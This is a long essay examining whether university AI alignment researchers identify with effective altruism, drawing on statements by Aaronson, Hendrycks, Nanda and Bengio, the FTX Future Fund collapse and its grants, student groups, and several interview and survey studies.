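In a 2024 paper, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked about why academics had come round to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a model's inner workings. They wrote that students need advisors, funders need grant recipients, and "There is free pizza." Professors who join for these reasons can supervise the movement's students and take its funders' money without changing their views on whether AI could end the world. Other language model researchers complained to Transformer that the newcomers didn't engage with mainstream academic venues. Krueger had made the same complaint on LessWrong. The researchers also said the newcomers kept reinventing existing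 methods.

### Scott Aaronson's change of mind

Aaronson, a computer scientist who works mainly on quantum computing, came to AI safety in 2022, when he took a year's leave at OpenAI. He had known the alignment community since about 2006, when he and Yudkowsky were reading and answering each other's blogs. On 14 November 2022, days after FTX collapsed, he lectured to the Effective Altruism club at his university. Häggström (2022), a mathematician who also gives talks on AI risk, thought the lecture was far better than any of his own.

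In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, Aaronson explained why he had always kept the alignment movement "at arm's length". Even supposing that a superintelligent AI may one day decide to kill everyone, and that we would be as powerless against it as chimpanzees are against us, he asked what anyone should do about it now. He partly applied effective altruism's own test, reminding the audience that people must be able to make progress on a problem as well as think it big. In his experience, a science makes progress only if it has either experiments or a rigorous mathematical theory. Quantum computing had the theory before it had the machines, but alignment seemed to him to have neither. Its researchers would therefore have no way to know when they had taken a wrong turn, and they risked working on whatever their influential leaders called important, which he compared to the dynamics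 of a cult.

He thought the result of the test had begun to change around 2019. Systems such as GPT-3 couldn't destroy the world, but researchers could experiment on them and see which safety measures worked. He told the club that he had never entirely subscribed to "orthodox" alignment but now subscribed to a "reform" version. He wanted one scientific field to cover worries ranging from biased systems already in use to speculative future ones, and to make progress that other scientists could recognise. He was still using the word "reform" in April 2023, in an interview for the AI safety podcast AXRP (Filan, 2023).

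In the lecture, Aaronson addressed effective altruists as "you". He had been thinking of entering an essay contest run by the now-defunct FTX Future Fund, and said he felt terrible for the projects that had lost their funding. That same month, he wrote in *Sam Bankman-Fried and the geometry of conscience* that he had never met the FTX founder but still expected people to ask him to answer for the scandal, because he and Bankman-Fried had so much in common. He condemned the alleged fraud but defended the plan it had damaged, which was to make a fortune and give it away. He said he had not done this partly because he lacked the temperament for business, and partly because he was selfish and preferred research, teaching and raising a family.

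Aaronson's strongest objection was to Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk. Bankman-Fried valued money linearly, so $15 billion was 15 times as good as $1 billion. On that view a coin toss for $15 billion or nothing is worth $7.5 billion, and he should give up a certain $1 billion to take it. Aaronson would have urged him to value money by its logarithm, or by some other curve that flattens as wealth grows. Suppose the loser of the toss still has $1,000. The natural logarithm of $1 billion is about 20.7, while the average for the toss is about 15.2 (half of 23.4 plus half of 6.9), so he should keep the billion. If the loser has nothing, the toss is infinitely bad on the logarithmic measure. Effective altruists can reply that a rich person's second billion may buy as many bed nets as the first, so money given away shouldn't lose value so quickly. But Aaronson pointed out that a loss on this scale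 also falls on customers, employees and the movement itself, which the simple calculation leaves out.

In June 2025, after a rationalist blogging conference in Berkeley, Aaronson wrote in *Guess I'm A Rationalist Now* that he was finally ready to call himself a rationalist after years of being coy about it. Of his four reasons for waiting, the first was that rationalists had seemed bizarrely obsessed with superhuman AI, an objection he dropped when the technology advanced. The second was cultural, since he was a married, middle-aged professor with two children and most of them were in their twenties and living in group houses, though many now had children too. He had also thought they resembled a cult with Yudkowsky as its guru, but at the conference he saw people argue with Yudkowsky as they would with anyone else.

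The last reason, which he called the deepest, was his fear that people whose approval he craved, including his academic colleagues, would sneer at him. He stopped caring only after years had passed and his place in the world was more secure. He wrote that all his beliefs were the same as before he took the name.

Aaronson's admission that he kept quiet because he feared ridicule is unusually good evidence of how professors handle such labels, because few people admit this. He could do so because he no longer feared ridicule, and he also had tenure, a large readership and an established reputation in another field. A doctoral student who agrees with him about everything has much more to lose, and would reasonably stay quiet for longer. Scott Alexander, the blogger whom Aaronson describes as the centre of the community's intellectual life, told him he had really joined one or two decades earlier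 without realising it. For most of that time, a member of the community would have disagreed with Aaronson about whether he belonged.

In the post, Aaronson accepted the name of a community close to effective altruism, but he did not mention effective altruism itself.

### Academics who accept the name

The Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord are effective altruists, but they are not alignment researchers. As founders of the movement, they don't have to decide, as a computer scientist does, whether to identify with it when a journalist asks. In *William MacAskill's Shortform*, MacAskill wrote that he planned to distance himself from the idea that he was "the face of" effective altruism or its spokesperson, which he said was neither accurate nor how he thought of himself. He stayed in the movement. But if its best-known founder doesn't want to answer for everyone else in it,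 a machine learning professor is unlikely to want to.

Ord accepted the name and was thinking about AI at around the same time. The philosopher Alice Crary (2023), a critic of the movement, described longtermism as the view of a conspicuous subset of effective altruists, many of them at the Future of Humanity Institute. Crary (2026), in *Doing Good in an Age of Big Tech and Declining Democracy*, reports that Ord was working with Bostrom by 2006 and was active on one of Yudkowsky's blogs by 2009, the year Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can. She adds that Yudkowsky had used the phrase "effective altruism" in a 2007 post. Crary grants that EA wasn't oriented towards AI at first, but argues that it grew out of discussions related to it. Her dates make it very likely that Ord knew these ideas, but they don't show that he got his views on poverty from them, since he may have had two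 separate interests.

The plainest statement of acceptance comes from Neel Nanda, an alignment researcher in industry. In *Neel Nanda's Quick takes*, he wrote after FTX that he still identified as an effective altruist, and not as "EA adjacent", a phrase people use when they are close to the movement but don't want its name. He said he was extremely against embezzlement, but thought FTX had nothing to do with whether one should look for the most effective ways to do good and then act on them. He also respected many people in the community. His view can't stand in for those of university professors, but it shows that an alignment researcher can keep the label while knowing how it might harm their reputation. Neither Krueger nor Aaronson is known to have said anything comparable.

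### Yoshua Bengio's motives

Bengio, a Montreal professor and a pioneer of modern AI, talked about his motives on the 80,000 Hours podcast. According to Wiblin's summary in *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026), he wants his children to have a future and a democracy to live in, and finds even "a 1% chance of something going really, really bad" unacceptable. He has apparently never said whether he considers himself an effective altruist. Appearing on the movement's best-known podcast doesn't show that he does, since its makers invite many people who aren't members.

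Bengio's reasons are not distinctively those of an effective altruist. His worry about his own children is a concern for particular people, though effective altruists worry about their children too. A strict maximiser would also weigh a 1 per cent risk against the benefits before rejecting it. If the "really, really bad" outcome is the death of everyone now alive, then a 1 per cent chance of it, like the higher odds that Russell quotes, is enough to alarm people of nearly any moral view. Bengio may have meant something short of extinction, and he was probably not proposing an exact rule.

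### Reasons for refusing and for accepting

The table sets the reasons side by side, with Hendrycks's included for comparison.

| Ground | Reasons for keeping a distance | Reasons for accepting a name |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | Hendrycks: special obligations; rejects strong longtermism | Nanda: endorses looking for the most effective ways to do good |
| Culture | Hendrycks: ego and deference in the Bay Area; Aaronson before 2025: group houses, a guru | Aaronson in 2025: families, open argument, good company |
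| Research standards | Krueger: little peer-reviewed work; Aaronson: for years, neither experiments nor theory | Aaronson: events bore out the early worry about AI |
| Reputation | Aaronson before 2025: fear of sneers | None; Nanda accepts the name despite the scandal |
| Dislike of group labels | Nobody gives this as a reason | None |

Among the alignment researchers, only Hendrycks rejects the label because of the movement's doctrines. That is surprising, because critics usually attack those doctrines, and professors who want to keep their distance might be expected to do the same. Disagreeing with longtermism doesn't put a person outside effective altruism. David Thorstad, a Vanderbilt philosopher who criticizes longtermism and writes the blog *Reflective Altruism*, told the podcast host Haimes that he wants his work on the subject to get people to spend more time and money on today's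 most pressing global problems. That aim would have suited the movement well in its early years, when it was mostly about poverty.

Complaints about research standards and culture can go away, since they depend on what other people do. Aaronson gave up his objection to the lack of experiments once there were models to experiment on, and his cultural objection weakened as the Rationalists grew older and had children. If safety researchers now publish more, Krueger has less to complain about than in 2023. Hendrycks's commitment to special obligations, by contrast, does not depend on how effective altruists behave.

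Nobody in this group refuses the label because they dislike all group labels. Aaronson came closest to doing so. At the conference where he took the name "Rationalist", he picked an argument with other Rationalists about free will and consciousness, and later wondered whether he had wanted to prove that he was still independent. When a reader called the name confusing, he answered that he hadn't invented it and preferred to use accepted names.

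Concern for reputation is the hardest reason to measure, because someone who avoids a label out of fear has an incentive to say nothing or to offer a more respectable reason, such as research standards. Aaronson's objections to the Rationalists' culture and to their preoccupation with AI appear to have been sincere, but by his own account they were not his deepest ones. Other professors' stated reasons may be incomplete in the same way, and a survey about reasons would have the same problem unless the answers were anonymous.

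Researchers who refuse the label and those who accept it also mostly don't disagree with each other. Nanda accepts a principle about how to do good, while Krueger criticises the community's publishing habits and Hendrycks partly criticises its manners. A researcher could agree with all three, and whether they then called themselves an effective altruist would depend on whether they took the name to mean the principle or the community.

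## What changed after the collapse of FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried was the most famous donor in effective altruism when his firm FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. A jury later convicted him of fraud. The scandal gave people near the movement a new reason to distance themselves from it. It is hard to tell how much of alignment researchers' distance from EA comes from the scandal by comparing what they said before and after it, because hardly any university researchers had said anything about EA beforehand, and OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen days after the bankruptcy filing, which may also have affected what they said.

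### The Future Fund's money for universities

Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 to support work that would improve humanity's long-term prospects. By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. AI accounted for 76 of them, worth about $20 million, and effective altruism itself for 61, worth about $34 million. The Centre for Effective Altruism alone had a grant of nearly $14 million. Readers of the fund's grant list could therefore see computer science professors listed alongside the movement's own institutions.

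Howcroft (2023), in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, calculated for Reuters that university-linked projects received more than $13 million. At least 20 researchers at universities such as Cornell, Princeton and Cambridge had grants of over $100,000 each. Much of the money had nothing to do with AI, including $1.55 million for a Boston University laboratory to develop antibodies and $500,000 for an economist at Brown to study long-term growth. At least seven of the grants announced by July 2022 were for university work on AI safety, totaling about $4 million.

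| Researcher | University | Amount announced | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lionel Levine | Cornell | $1,500,000 | Alignment theory in the mathematics department |
| Anca Dragan | UC Berkeley | $800,000 | Algorithms that help AI systems learn people's underlying values |
| Sergey Levine | UC Berkeley | $600,000 | The risk that language models will deceive and persuade |
| Olle Häggström | Chalmers | $380,000 | Existential risk and AI risk, with outreach and policy work |
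| Gabriel Recchia | Cambridge | $380,000 | Training language models to find flaws in other models' arguments |
| Daniel Brown | Utah | $280,000 | Checking whether an AI system's values match people's |
| Claudia Shi | Columbia | $100,000 | Research assistants for a doctoral student's safety work |

Only Häggström's description mentions existential risk, and none of the seven mentions effective altruism. Häggström's grant came through one of the fund's "regrantors", more than 100 people the fund had given budgets to make grants, usually with approval within 72 hours. That suggests someone the fund trusted knew him. The other six grants seem to have come through an open call, for which the fund received over 1,700 applications and funded 69. Researchers could apply to the call without knowing anybody, but it was open for only three weeks, and a reader of the fund's progress report doubted that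 this was long enough for people outside EA networks. Another reader, who had EA connections, heard of the fund only after the call had closed.

The fund also announced money for competitions, which reached people with no connection to it. It put up $50,000 for a contest at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to detect neural networks that someone has secretly trained to misbehave on a trigger, and $250,000 in prizes for finding tasks that larger language models do worse than smaller ones. It also announced $490,000 for a summer programme in machine learning safety for up to 100 students. Entering one of these contests is not evidence of what a student thinks of the sponsor.

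### What recipients lost, returned or kept

The Future Fund's team resigned on Thursday 10 November, according to Fortune (2022), although Reuters gives the following day. William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, was among the five people who signed the announcement and had to tell academics that the fund would probably not honour many of its grants.

Korbinian Kettnaker had just begun a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge, relying on a $158,000 grant that hadn't yet arrived. His college gave him until 31 January to find other money. He couldn't, and he left the next day. People who had already received their grants might have to return them. Under US bankruptcy law, a court can order recipients to return payments made in the 90 days before a bankruptcy for the benefit of creditors, which lawyers call a clawback. In February 2023 FTX asked everyone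 who had received money from the bankrupt companies to return it by the end of the month, and threatened legal action. One American student with a grant of more than $150,000 told Howcroft that they were trying to give it back. The student believed hundreds of others held grants of $10,000 to $50,000. That looks too high, since the fund had made only 119 grants under $50,000 by June 2022, though it continued to make grants after that.

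The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, had received a $1.25 million grant. Its staff wrote in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the money "morally (if not legally)" belonged to FTX's customers or creditors, and that they would set it aside. They called this an easy decision because they had spent little of the grant and had other supporters, and they thought the question was harder for groups that had already spent theirs. They reserved the right to reconsider if customers unexpectedly got their money back. To a large extent that happened, because FTX's advisers found missing assets, the crypto market recovered, and the estate sold FTX's shares in the AI company Anthropic for more than $880 million. Fortune (2025) reported that repayments would follow prices on the day of the bankruptcy, so someone who had held a bitcoin would get about $17,000, although bitcoin was trading at $96,000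 at the time of the report. ARC returned its grant to the estate in 2024 anyway, less legal and administrative costs.

Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety had received far more. In October 2023, FTX's new managers told the bankruptcy court that the company had transferred at least $6.5 million to the centre in 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). They asked for a subpoena to obtain details of the payments and any contracts, but did not yet demand repayment. By contrast, as soon as a lawsuit drew attention to Stanford's FTX gifts of more than $5.5 million, the university promised to return them. Those gifts were largely for pandemic research, according to Blockworks' *Stanford University to return FTX donations worth $5.5M*, so they are weak evidence about AI safety.

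The threat to smaller recipients faded. Molly (2024) told EA Forum readers that the two-year limit on claims against grantees in the US had passed in November 2024 and that the estate had not applied to extend it. Grantees were therefore probably safe from claims there, unless FTX had already sued them or they had signed an agreement to pause the time limit. One forum user with a small grant then gave all of it to charity, partly through GiveWell.

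For those two years, anyone who had taken FTX money had a legal reason to stay quiet, whatever they thought of effective altruism. A bankruptcy lawyer consulted by about a dozen recipients told Reuters that many of them would "sit tight for now". Cornell, Princeton, Brown and Cambridge didn't answer Reuters' questions. A grantee who stopped talking about EA at the end of 2022 may have been embarrassed, but may also have been avoiding legal risk.

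### Researchers before and after

No university alignment researcher who has discussed effective altruism publicly seems to have called themselves an effective altruist before November 2022 and then dropped the name. The public record changed mainly in the number of researchers who commented on the movement.

Hendrycks comes closest to fitting the idea that FTX drove researchers away from effective altruism. His first known denial of the label came eight months after the collapse, when he was running a centre that had taken millions from Bankman-Fried's company, so a sceptic could say he had a strong motive to distance himself from the movement. But he says he became dissatisfied at the start of his doctorate, well before the collapse, and his complaints about the Bay Area don't depend on FTX's failure. Nobody can check his recollection against anything he published at the time. It is plausible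 partly because Steinhardt made a similar complaint in 2014, when Bankman-Fried was unknown.

Aaronson moved the other way, calling himself a Rationalist only after the scandal, despite his fear of sneers. The Rationalists are a neighbouring community to EA, so he could adopt their name without having to answer for Bankman-Fried. Nanda, who works in industry, kept the EA label.

Dragan, who had an $800,000 grant from the fund, was as silent about effective altruism before the scandal as afterward, so her silence is probably not a response to the scandal.

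Comparing researchers' statements from before and after the collapse can't easily show more than this, because before 2022 nobody had much reason to ask them about effective altruism. Suppose two alignment professors said nothing publicly about the movement in 2019, and both deny being effective altruists when a reporter asks in 2023. One never identified with the movement, while the other was quietly a member in 2019 and became ashamed of it after FTX. Their public records are identical, though only the second professor had a change of mind. Telling them apart would require something the second wrote privately or on a forum before the collapse, and people who have left a movement don't usually volunteer that.

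### Student groups

Student groups are easier to date because they have founders and names. The Harvard AI Safety Team is the clearest case of a group separate from its campus effective altruism club, but FTX's collapse that November cannot have been the reason, because students founded the team in spring 2022. It aimed to encourage undergraduates to go into technical AI safety. By March 2023, according to The Harvard Crimson, it had 35 Harvard and MIT members and a fellowship programme of roughly 50 more students. An organiser quoted in the Crimson's *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?* estimated that the campus EA group's introductory fellowship had about 40 people the previous autumn. The new group was already similar in size to the old one's main programme.

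*Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* credits some of the groups' success to outreach that concentrated on the technically interesting parts of alignment "rather than its altruistic importance". A computer science student who enjoys hard problems may come to a meeting about neural networks but skip one about moral duty. This practical reason for the approach would have applied even if FTX had not collapsed.

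These groups still had connections with the movement, though. A person who helped set up the MIT group had earlier run Stanford's effective altruism student group, and argued on the EA Forum for focusing on AI safety instead of general EA recruitment. The organiser's main doubt was that AI risk had become much less neglected, a type of consideration effective altruists use to choose between causes. Open Philanthropy gave $1.17 million to the non-profit that supports the Harvard and MIT groups, on top of an earlier grant in December 2023. The Centre for Effective Altruism also planned to hire someone to develop a project, independent of the centre, to help university AI safety groups, so some of the separation was the movement's own policy.

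Effective altruists had been debating for some time whether AI safety should separate from EA. In a 2022 post on the EA Forum, Barnes argued that AI safety should ideally mature into a field independent of EA. When others on the forum proposed separate conferences and student groups for AI safety, one user worried that this would reduce the range of opinions in each community, since people who care about AI and people who care about poverty would stop meeting. Another expected the attendees to overlap heavily at first and gradually less over time.

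Whether young researchers say they have been involved in effective altruism may depend on when they entered the field. A student who joins an AI safety team in her first year and later starts a doctorate in the subject can truthfully say she has never been in an effective altruism group. Ten years earlier, she might have learned the arguments through such a group and answered differently, but she might have believed much the same things about AI.

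Some students left EA itself with hard feelings. *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, by a former member of Columbia's group, criticises poor habits of reasoning, retreats that can be manipulative, and payments to student organisers. It describes "EA disillusionment and betrayal", but FTX is not among the three complaints it lists at the start. By contrast, 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) reports that students at the University of Pennsylvania had revived their effective altruism club with AI as its central concern.

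### Three possible causes of distance

The collapse of FTX hurt effective altruism in general. According to AFP's article in the Khaleej Times, the movement grew steadily until 2022 and then had several difficult years. Robinson, of the Centre for Effective Altruism, thinks it is now recovering, and points to attendance at its New York conference. His job gives him a reason to be optimistic, but if he is right, the effect of FTX on researchers should be weakening too.

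The spread of AI safety into mainstream computer science would reduce the share of researchers who identify with effective altruism even if nobody gave up the label. Transformer reported that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career alignment researchers with mentors, had risen about twentyfold in three years, and that it had become almost as hard to get into as Harvard. As an invented example, if a field grows from 100 researchers, 60 of them effective altruists, to 400 researchers, 100 of them effective altruists, the effective altruists' share falls from 60 to 25 per cent although their number has grown and none of them has given up the label. An observer at a conference would notice a much smaller share of people talking about EA, and might well blame the FTX scandal.

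The fight over OpenAI's board is a third possible reason for refusing the label. In November 2023 the directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Two of the directors who removed him had ties to effective altruism, and many commentators blamed the movement. This may have done more damage than FTX among people working in AI, since it involved their own industry and seemed to show effective altruists trying to take charge of it. But no university alignment researcher is known to have given it as a reason for refusing the label. It also can't explain Hendrycks's first denial, which came four months before the dismissal.

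The causes probably reinforced each other. Once researchers could find colleagues, students and an audience in ordinary computer science departments, it was easier to give up the EA connection, and two scandals gave them more reason to. My guess is that growth matters most for the field as a whole and that scandal matters more for people who already had a connection to lose, but the dates alone can't establish this.

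### People who now only "work on AI safety"

Some effective altruists think the distancing goes much further than the public statements suggest. An essay on the EA Forum, written after 80,000 Hours announced it would concentrate on AI, claimed that many people who once identified as effective altruists now describe themselves solely as working on AI safety. The author wrote that this felt to insiders less like a trend than "a tidal wave".

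The evidence in the essay is thin. It opens with a retreat of about 25 people, run by a local EA group that had taken a neutral name. Only three or four were vegetarian, where before 2023 the author would have expected about 70 per cent, and a talk about giving away one's earnings was poorly received. But the author labels the scene as fictionalised, so it can only illustrate an impression. The decision by 80,000 Hours is better evidence because it is public, though it concerns one organisation's choice of cause, not what its staff call themselves. The author also mentions university groups that converted to AI safety or "AI security", but doesn't count them.

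The author doesn't think FTX explains everything. People may be trying to cut ties with the past, but the author allows that they may also be responding to faster progress in AI, or being more candid about what they had always wanted recruits to do. The author accepts that a researcher can reasonably leave EA unmentioned, because the name makes alliances harder, but objects to people running the movement down and forgetting that AI safety was supposed to be a means of doing good. One commenter worried that someone who plays down existential risk to gain influence might gradually stop caring about it. If that is happening, people who first dropped the label out of tact could end up changing their beliefs, and outsiders would find it hard to tell when.

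The claim that people dropped the effective altruist name after FTX collapsed fits organisations and their staff better than it fits professors. Russell, Krueger and Dragan can't have dropped the name if they never used it. A proper check would find people who called themselves effective altruists in 2021, including some who were then doctoral students, and ask them again now. The essay relies on its author's acquaintances, who are the people most likely to have been effective altruists before the collapse.

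## What interview studies and surveys find

There seems to be no published survey of whether university alignment researchers consider themselves effective altruists. Several studies cover related questions, such as what people in AI safety believe, how they work, and what they think of their own movement. Most of the participants work outside universities, but a few are professors.

### The "AI safety epistemic community"

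Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) began their study in 2022, when Bankman-Fried's money was reaching AI safety researchers. They published *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* in April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the online journal First Monday. According to CITP's summary for a talk by Ahmed, they contend that the ideas of effective altruism, longtermism and the study of existential risk are foundational to AI safety. They argue that the overlapping communities interested in those ideas have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community".

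They define an epistemic community as a group with clearly defined shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. Political scientists often give the example of the atmospheric scientists behind the treaty to protect the ozone layer, who agreed on how to measure the damage and agreed that governments should stop it. People can belong to such a community without adopting a label for themselves.

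Ahmed and her four colleagues studied how the AI safety community forms and passes on its ideas through web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research papers, and prize competitions. Roughly, a newcomer learns the arguments on a forum, becomes convinced by a forecast that the problem is urgent, finds the worry turned into technical problems in papers, and works on one for prize money. The paper opens with an imagined computer science student who goes through much of this and ends up building language models at a tech company. The researchers say many real careers look much like hers.

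They provide good evidence of how ideas spread, but not of how many researchers accept them. They write that members of the community have dispersed into academia, industry and policy organisations, but don't estimate how many professors belong. Their definition also makes professors hard to classify, because it requires sharing both the community's methods and its values. A professor who enters a prize competition and cites a forum post has taken part in two of the four activities, but may share the methods without the values.

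In a podcast interview, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Ahmed gave two examples of such people. Some computer science professors used FTX Future Fund money to buy themselves out of teaching for a semester and thought of it as a grant like any other. Others wore effective altruist merchandise and told her they liked the community but didn't agree with all its ideas. Ahmed treats both as signs that the movement was reaching people who hadn't examined it. They also suggest that it could reach people without fully persuading them.

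Ahmed also said that Molly Crockett, a Princeton academic, had asked her whether this community had a custom like the requirement that researchers disclose tobacco money. Ahmed answered that it had the opposite. She and some colleagues had seen forum users suggest leaving out a project's connection to EA or playing it down. If that is common, a lab website that doesn't mention EA is even weaker evidence than it seemed. But Ahmed didn't say how many such posts there were, or whether any university researcher wrote one.

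A LessWrong user's post of the paper's abstract and introduction drew three comments. One reader found the long blocks of text hard to read and couldn't find the main takeaway. The user replied that they hadn't written the text, and the other comment was about formatting. Nobody disputed or defended the claim that the communities had merged.

Some papers in the special issue had met a more serious objection. Jacob Metcalf, one of its editors, told Hendrix that earlier reviewers had found them too negative about the community, or too ready to generalise about people. He didn't say which papers. He thinks those reviewers were enforcing a norm against criticising computer scientists. The editors had the contributors review one another, which made it easier to publish criticism. But the contributors probably shared one another's suspicions, so they were less likely to object to generalisations.

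University researchers can work in a field whose founding ideas came from effective altruists without holding those ideas themselves. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, a later essay, nevertheless treats the culture that Ahmed and her colleagues describe as driving much of today's research and policymaking. Ahmed's group was also studying the working practices of people in alignment, which is closer to the question of whether researchers accept being identified with effective altruism, but the Princeton notice describes that project only as in progress.

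### Seventeen experts on the movement's mistakes

While Ahmed and her colleagues looked at the AI safety community from outside, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts within it for *Big Picture AI Safety*, between March 2023 and February 2024. He was a communications specialist at FAR.AI, a non-profit that does alignment research. He asked everyone roughly the same questions, including whether the community had made any big mistakes. He did not ask whether they were effective altruists.

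| Mistake | Respondents who raised it |
|---|---|
| Too much abstract argument and too little experiment | 9 |
| Too insular | 8 |
| Poor communication with the wider world | 6 |
| Helping to bring OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind into being | 5 |
| Too little independent thought | 4 |
| Advocating a pause in AI development | 3 |
| Neglecting the public and government | 3 |

These are minimum figures, because not every subject came up in every interview. Nine people complained about abstract argument, for example, but the other eight weren't necessarily content with it. McLean picked people partly for variety of opinion and partly because he could easily reach them, and warns that they may not represent the movement. Everyone he asked took the existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Nobody from MIRI was available, although several respondents criticised it.

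At least two of the 17, Krueger and Gillian Hadfield, were professors. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), a survey of expert opinion, lists Hadfield as a participant from the University of Toronto. McLean doesn't give affiliations, so a few of the others may have been doctoral students.

Most of the respondents who complained about messaging thought some advocates sounded too extreme or weird. Krueger, a professor, instead thought the community was too afraid of sensational language, such as saying that AI might take over, which gets attention and states the concern clearly. This is compatible with his years of telling the same people to write for academics, because here he was talking about communicating with the public.

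Hadfield, speaking from the social sciences, said many safety researchers get norms and values wrong because they don't consult the people who study them. Engineers tend to assume a fixed set of "human values" that everybody can agree on, whereas she sees values as the product of how people behave towards one another. She gave the example of old signs that still tell people to wear a mask. Everyone knows the rule no longer applies in most places, and an AI system would have to work that out too. She was criticizing how the field sets up its central problem, and we can't tell from this whether she would accept being called an effective altruist.

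Insiders made some of the same complaints as Hendrycks. Four people complained of deference and nine of theorising, and they included people with close ties to the movement. Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, thought that researchers at MIRI and elsewhere had been too secretive about their results. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, thought it quite possible that the safety community had done harm overall. (He was McLean's boss as well as his interviewee, and commented on the draft, so at least the project didn't spare the movement for his sake.)

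Only one of the quoted criticisms attacks an effective altruist doctrine by name. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, believes that effective altruists developed longtermism basically to make AI safety rank first among causes. Richard Ngo's worry is more likely to put off a professor. He thought that AI safety people were always trying to raise money, gain influence in companies and governments, and get jobs for people who agreed with them. They may have good reasons for this, but an outsider can't easily tell them from people who just want power. A researcher who accepted the label could expect the same doubt about her motives. Gleave wanted more voices independent of the AI companies, for example in universities, and a professor is less useful in that role if readers suspect she belongs to a faction.

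### Alignment researchers and effective altruists compared

AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, ran two surveys in early 2024. About 125 alignment researchers answered one, and about 250 effective altruists answered the other. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* compares the results.

| | Alignment researchers | Effective altruists |
|---|---|---|
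| Age | Most under 30 | Most over 30 |
| Men to women | Almost 9 to 1 | About 2 to 1 |
| Politically progressive to some extent | About 55% | About 80% |
| Two or more years in the community | About 40% | About 65% |
| Compassion as a moral value | High | Significantly higher |
| Liberty as a moral value | Leans towards it | Leans away from it |

The compassion and liberty scores come from a standard questionnaire about which considerations people find morally important. Both groups put little weight on tradition. The differences show that the alignment researchers AE Studio reached differ from effective altruists who work on something else, such as poverty or animal welfare. They don't show whether alignment researchers are effective altruists, because AE Studio defined its effective altruists as people who were not doing technical alignment work. An alignment researcher who was also an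 effective altruist was counted only as an alignment researcher. AE Studio doesn't report how many of the 125 alignment researchers considered themselves effective altruists.

The sample is also poorly suited to questions about universities. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) say in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* that they found virtually all the alignment researchers by posting on LessWrong. A professor who doesn't read the site probably never heard of the survey. For each eligible response, AE Studio gave $40 to a safety organisation that the respondent chose, such as AI Safety Camp, a training programme. The invitation, *Survey for alignment researchers*, valued this at $120 to $240 per hour of a researcher's time. The donations gave people who already liked those organisations a good reason to take part, but gave little reason to people who had never heard of them or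 wanted to keep away from them.

One reader who started the survey but gave up suspected that the respondents were mostly junior and less involved in the field than the term "alignment researcher" suggests. AE Studio replied that about 80 per cent had funding for their work and about 75 per cent had done it for over a year. Both could be right, because someone with a grant and 18 months' experience is a real alignment researcher but is far more likely to be a doctoral student or a fellowship holder than a professor.

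Respondents who named their employers listed about two dozen organisations. Only Carnegie Mellon, Dalhousie, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and FOCAL, a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon, are clearly university employers. AE Studio doesn't say how many respondents came from each organisation, so the number of university researchers could be as low as about four, or several times that.

### What the movement's own surveys add

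AE Studio put most of its questions about the movement to the effective altruists. Over a year after FTX collapsed, it asked them whether the crisis reflected deeper problems with EA. Most answered near the middle of the scale, and about as many agreed as disagreed. People who had left the movement because of the collapse were presumably less likely to answer, so opinion may have been more critical at first. AE Studio doesn't report what alignment researchers thought.

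It also asked effective altruists to rate how promising various causes were and to guess how other effective altruists would rate them. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave AI risk an average of 3.84 and expected the others to give it 4.43. About a quarter agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, and around 45 per cent disagreed. If members overestimate how much other members care about AI, outsiders may well overestimate it too.

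However, someone who works on the movement's own EA Survey, which has a larger and broader sample, disputed the result in the comments on the EA Forum copy of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. Across all the EA Survey's respondents, global poverty came out slightly ahead of AI risk, with animal welfare well behind both. The most committed members ranked AI risk and biosecurity highest, both among the more than 500 respondents who worked for EA organisations and among the 800 or so working directly on a cause. AE Studio replied that its own respondents were also highly committed, since each spent over five hours a week on a cause. The person from the EA Survey answered that this couldn't explain the difference, because the EA Survey's committed members showed the opposite pattern.

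Some of the gap is probably due to wording. AE Studio asked whether each cause was promising, so a respondent could say yes to all of them. The EA Survey asked which causes should get more of the movement's resources, which forces a choice. A person might call a small, neglected cause promising and still want most of the resources to go elsewhere. AE Studio accepted that the EA Survey's figures on priorities were the better guide to action, and they are also the better guide here.

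If the most committed members care most about AI, Hendrycks and the effective altruist who told him he was describing a single local group could both be reporting honestly. A doctoral student working on AI risk in the Bay Area will mostly meet those committed members, not the larger number who give to poverty charities and rarely attend events.

The EA Survey also asked people dissatisfied with the movement to say why. Of those, 22 per cent mentioned its choice of causes, and 16 per cent mentioned too much attention to AI, existential risk or longtermism. The second group thinks the movement has become too focused on the concerns that alignment researchers are assumed to share with it.

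We can't work out from any of this what share of alignment professors are effective altruists. The EA Survey's respondents are people involved with the movement, so professors with no connection to it have no reason to respond. Even if the survey counted every computer science professor who answered, we would know how many identify as effective altruists but not how many don't.

### Studies that began with academics or other experts

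Other researchers have recruited participants without relying on effective altruism forums. In 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, choosing most of them because they had papers at leading machine learning conferences. According to *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers*, the interviews covered the alignment problem and the researchers' interest in working on it. Forty-one per cent had heard of AI alignment. Five or six months later, 51 per cent said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs.

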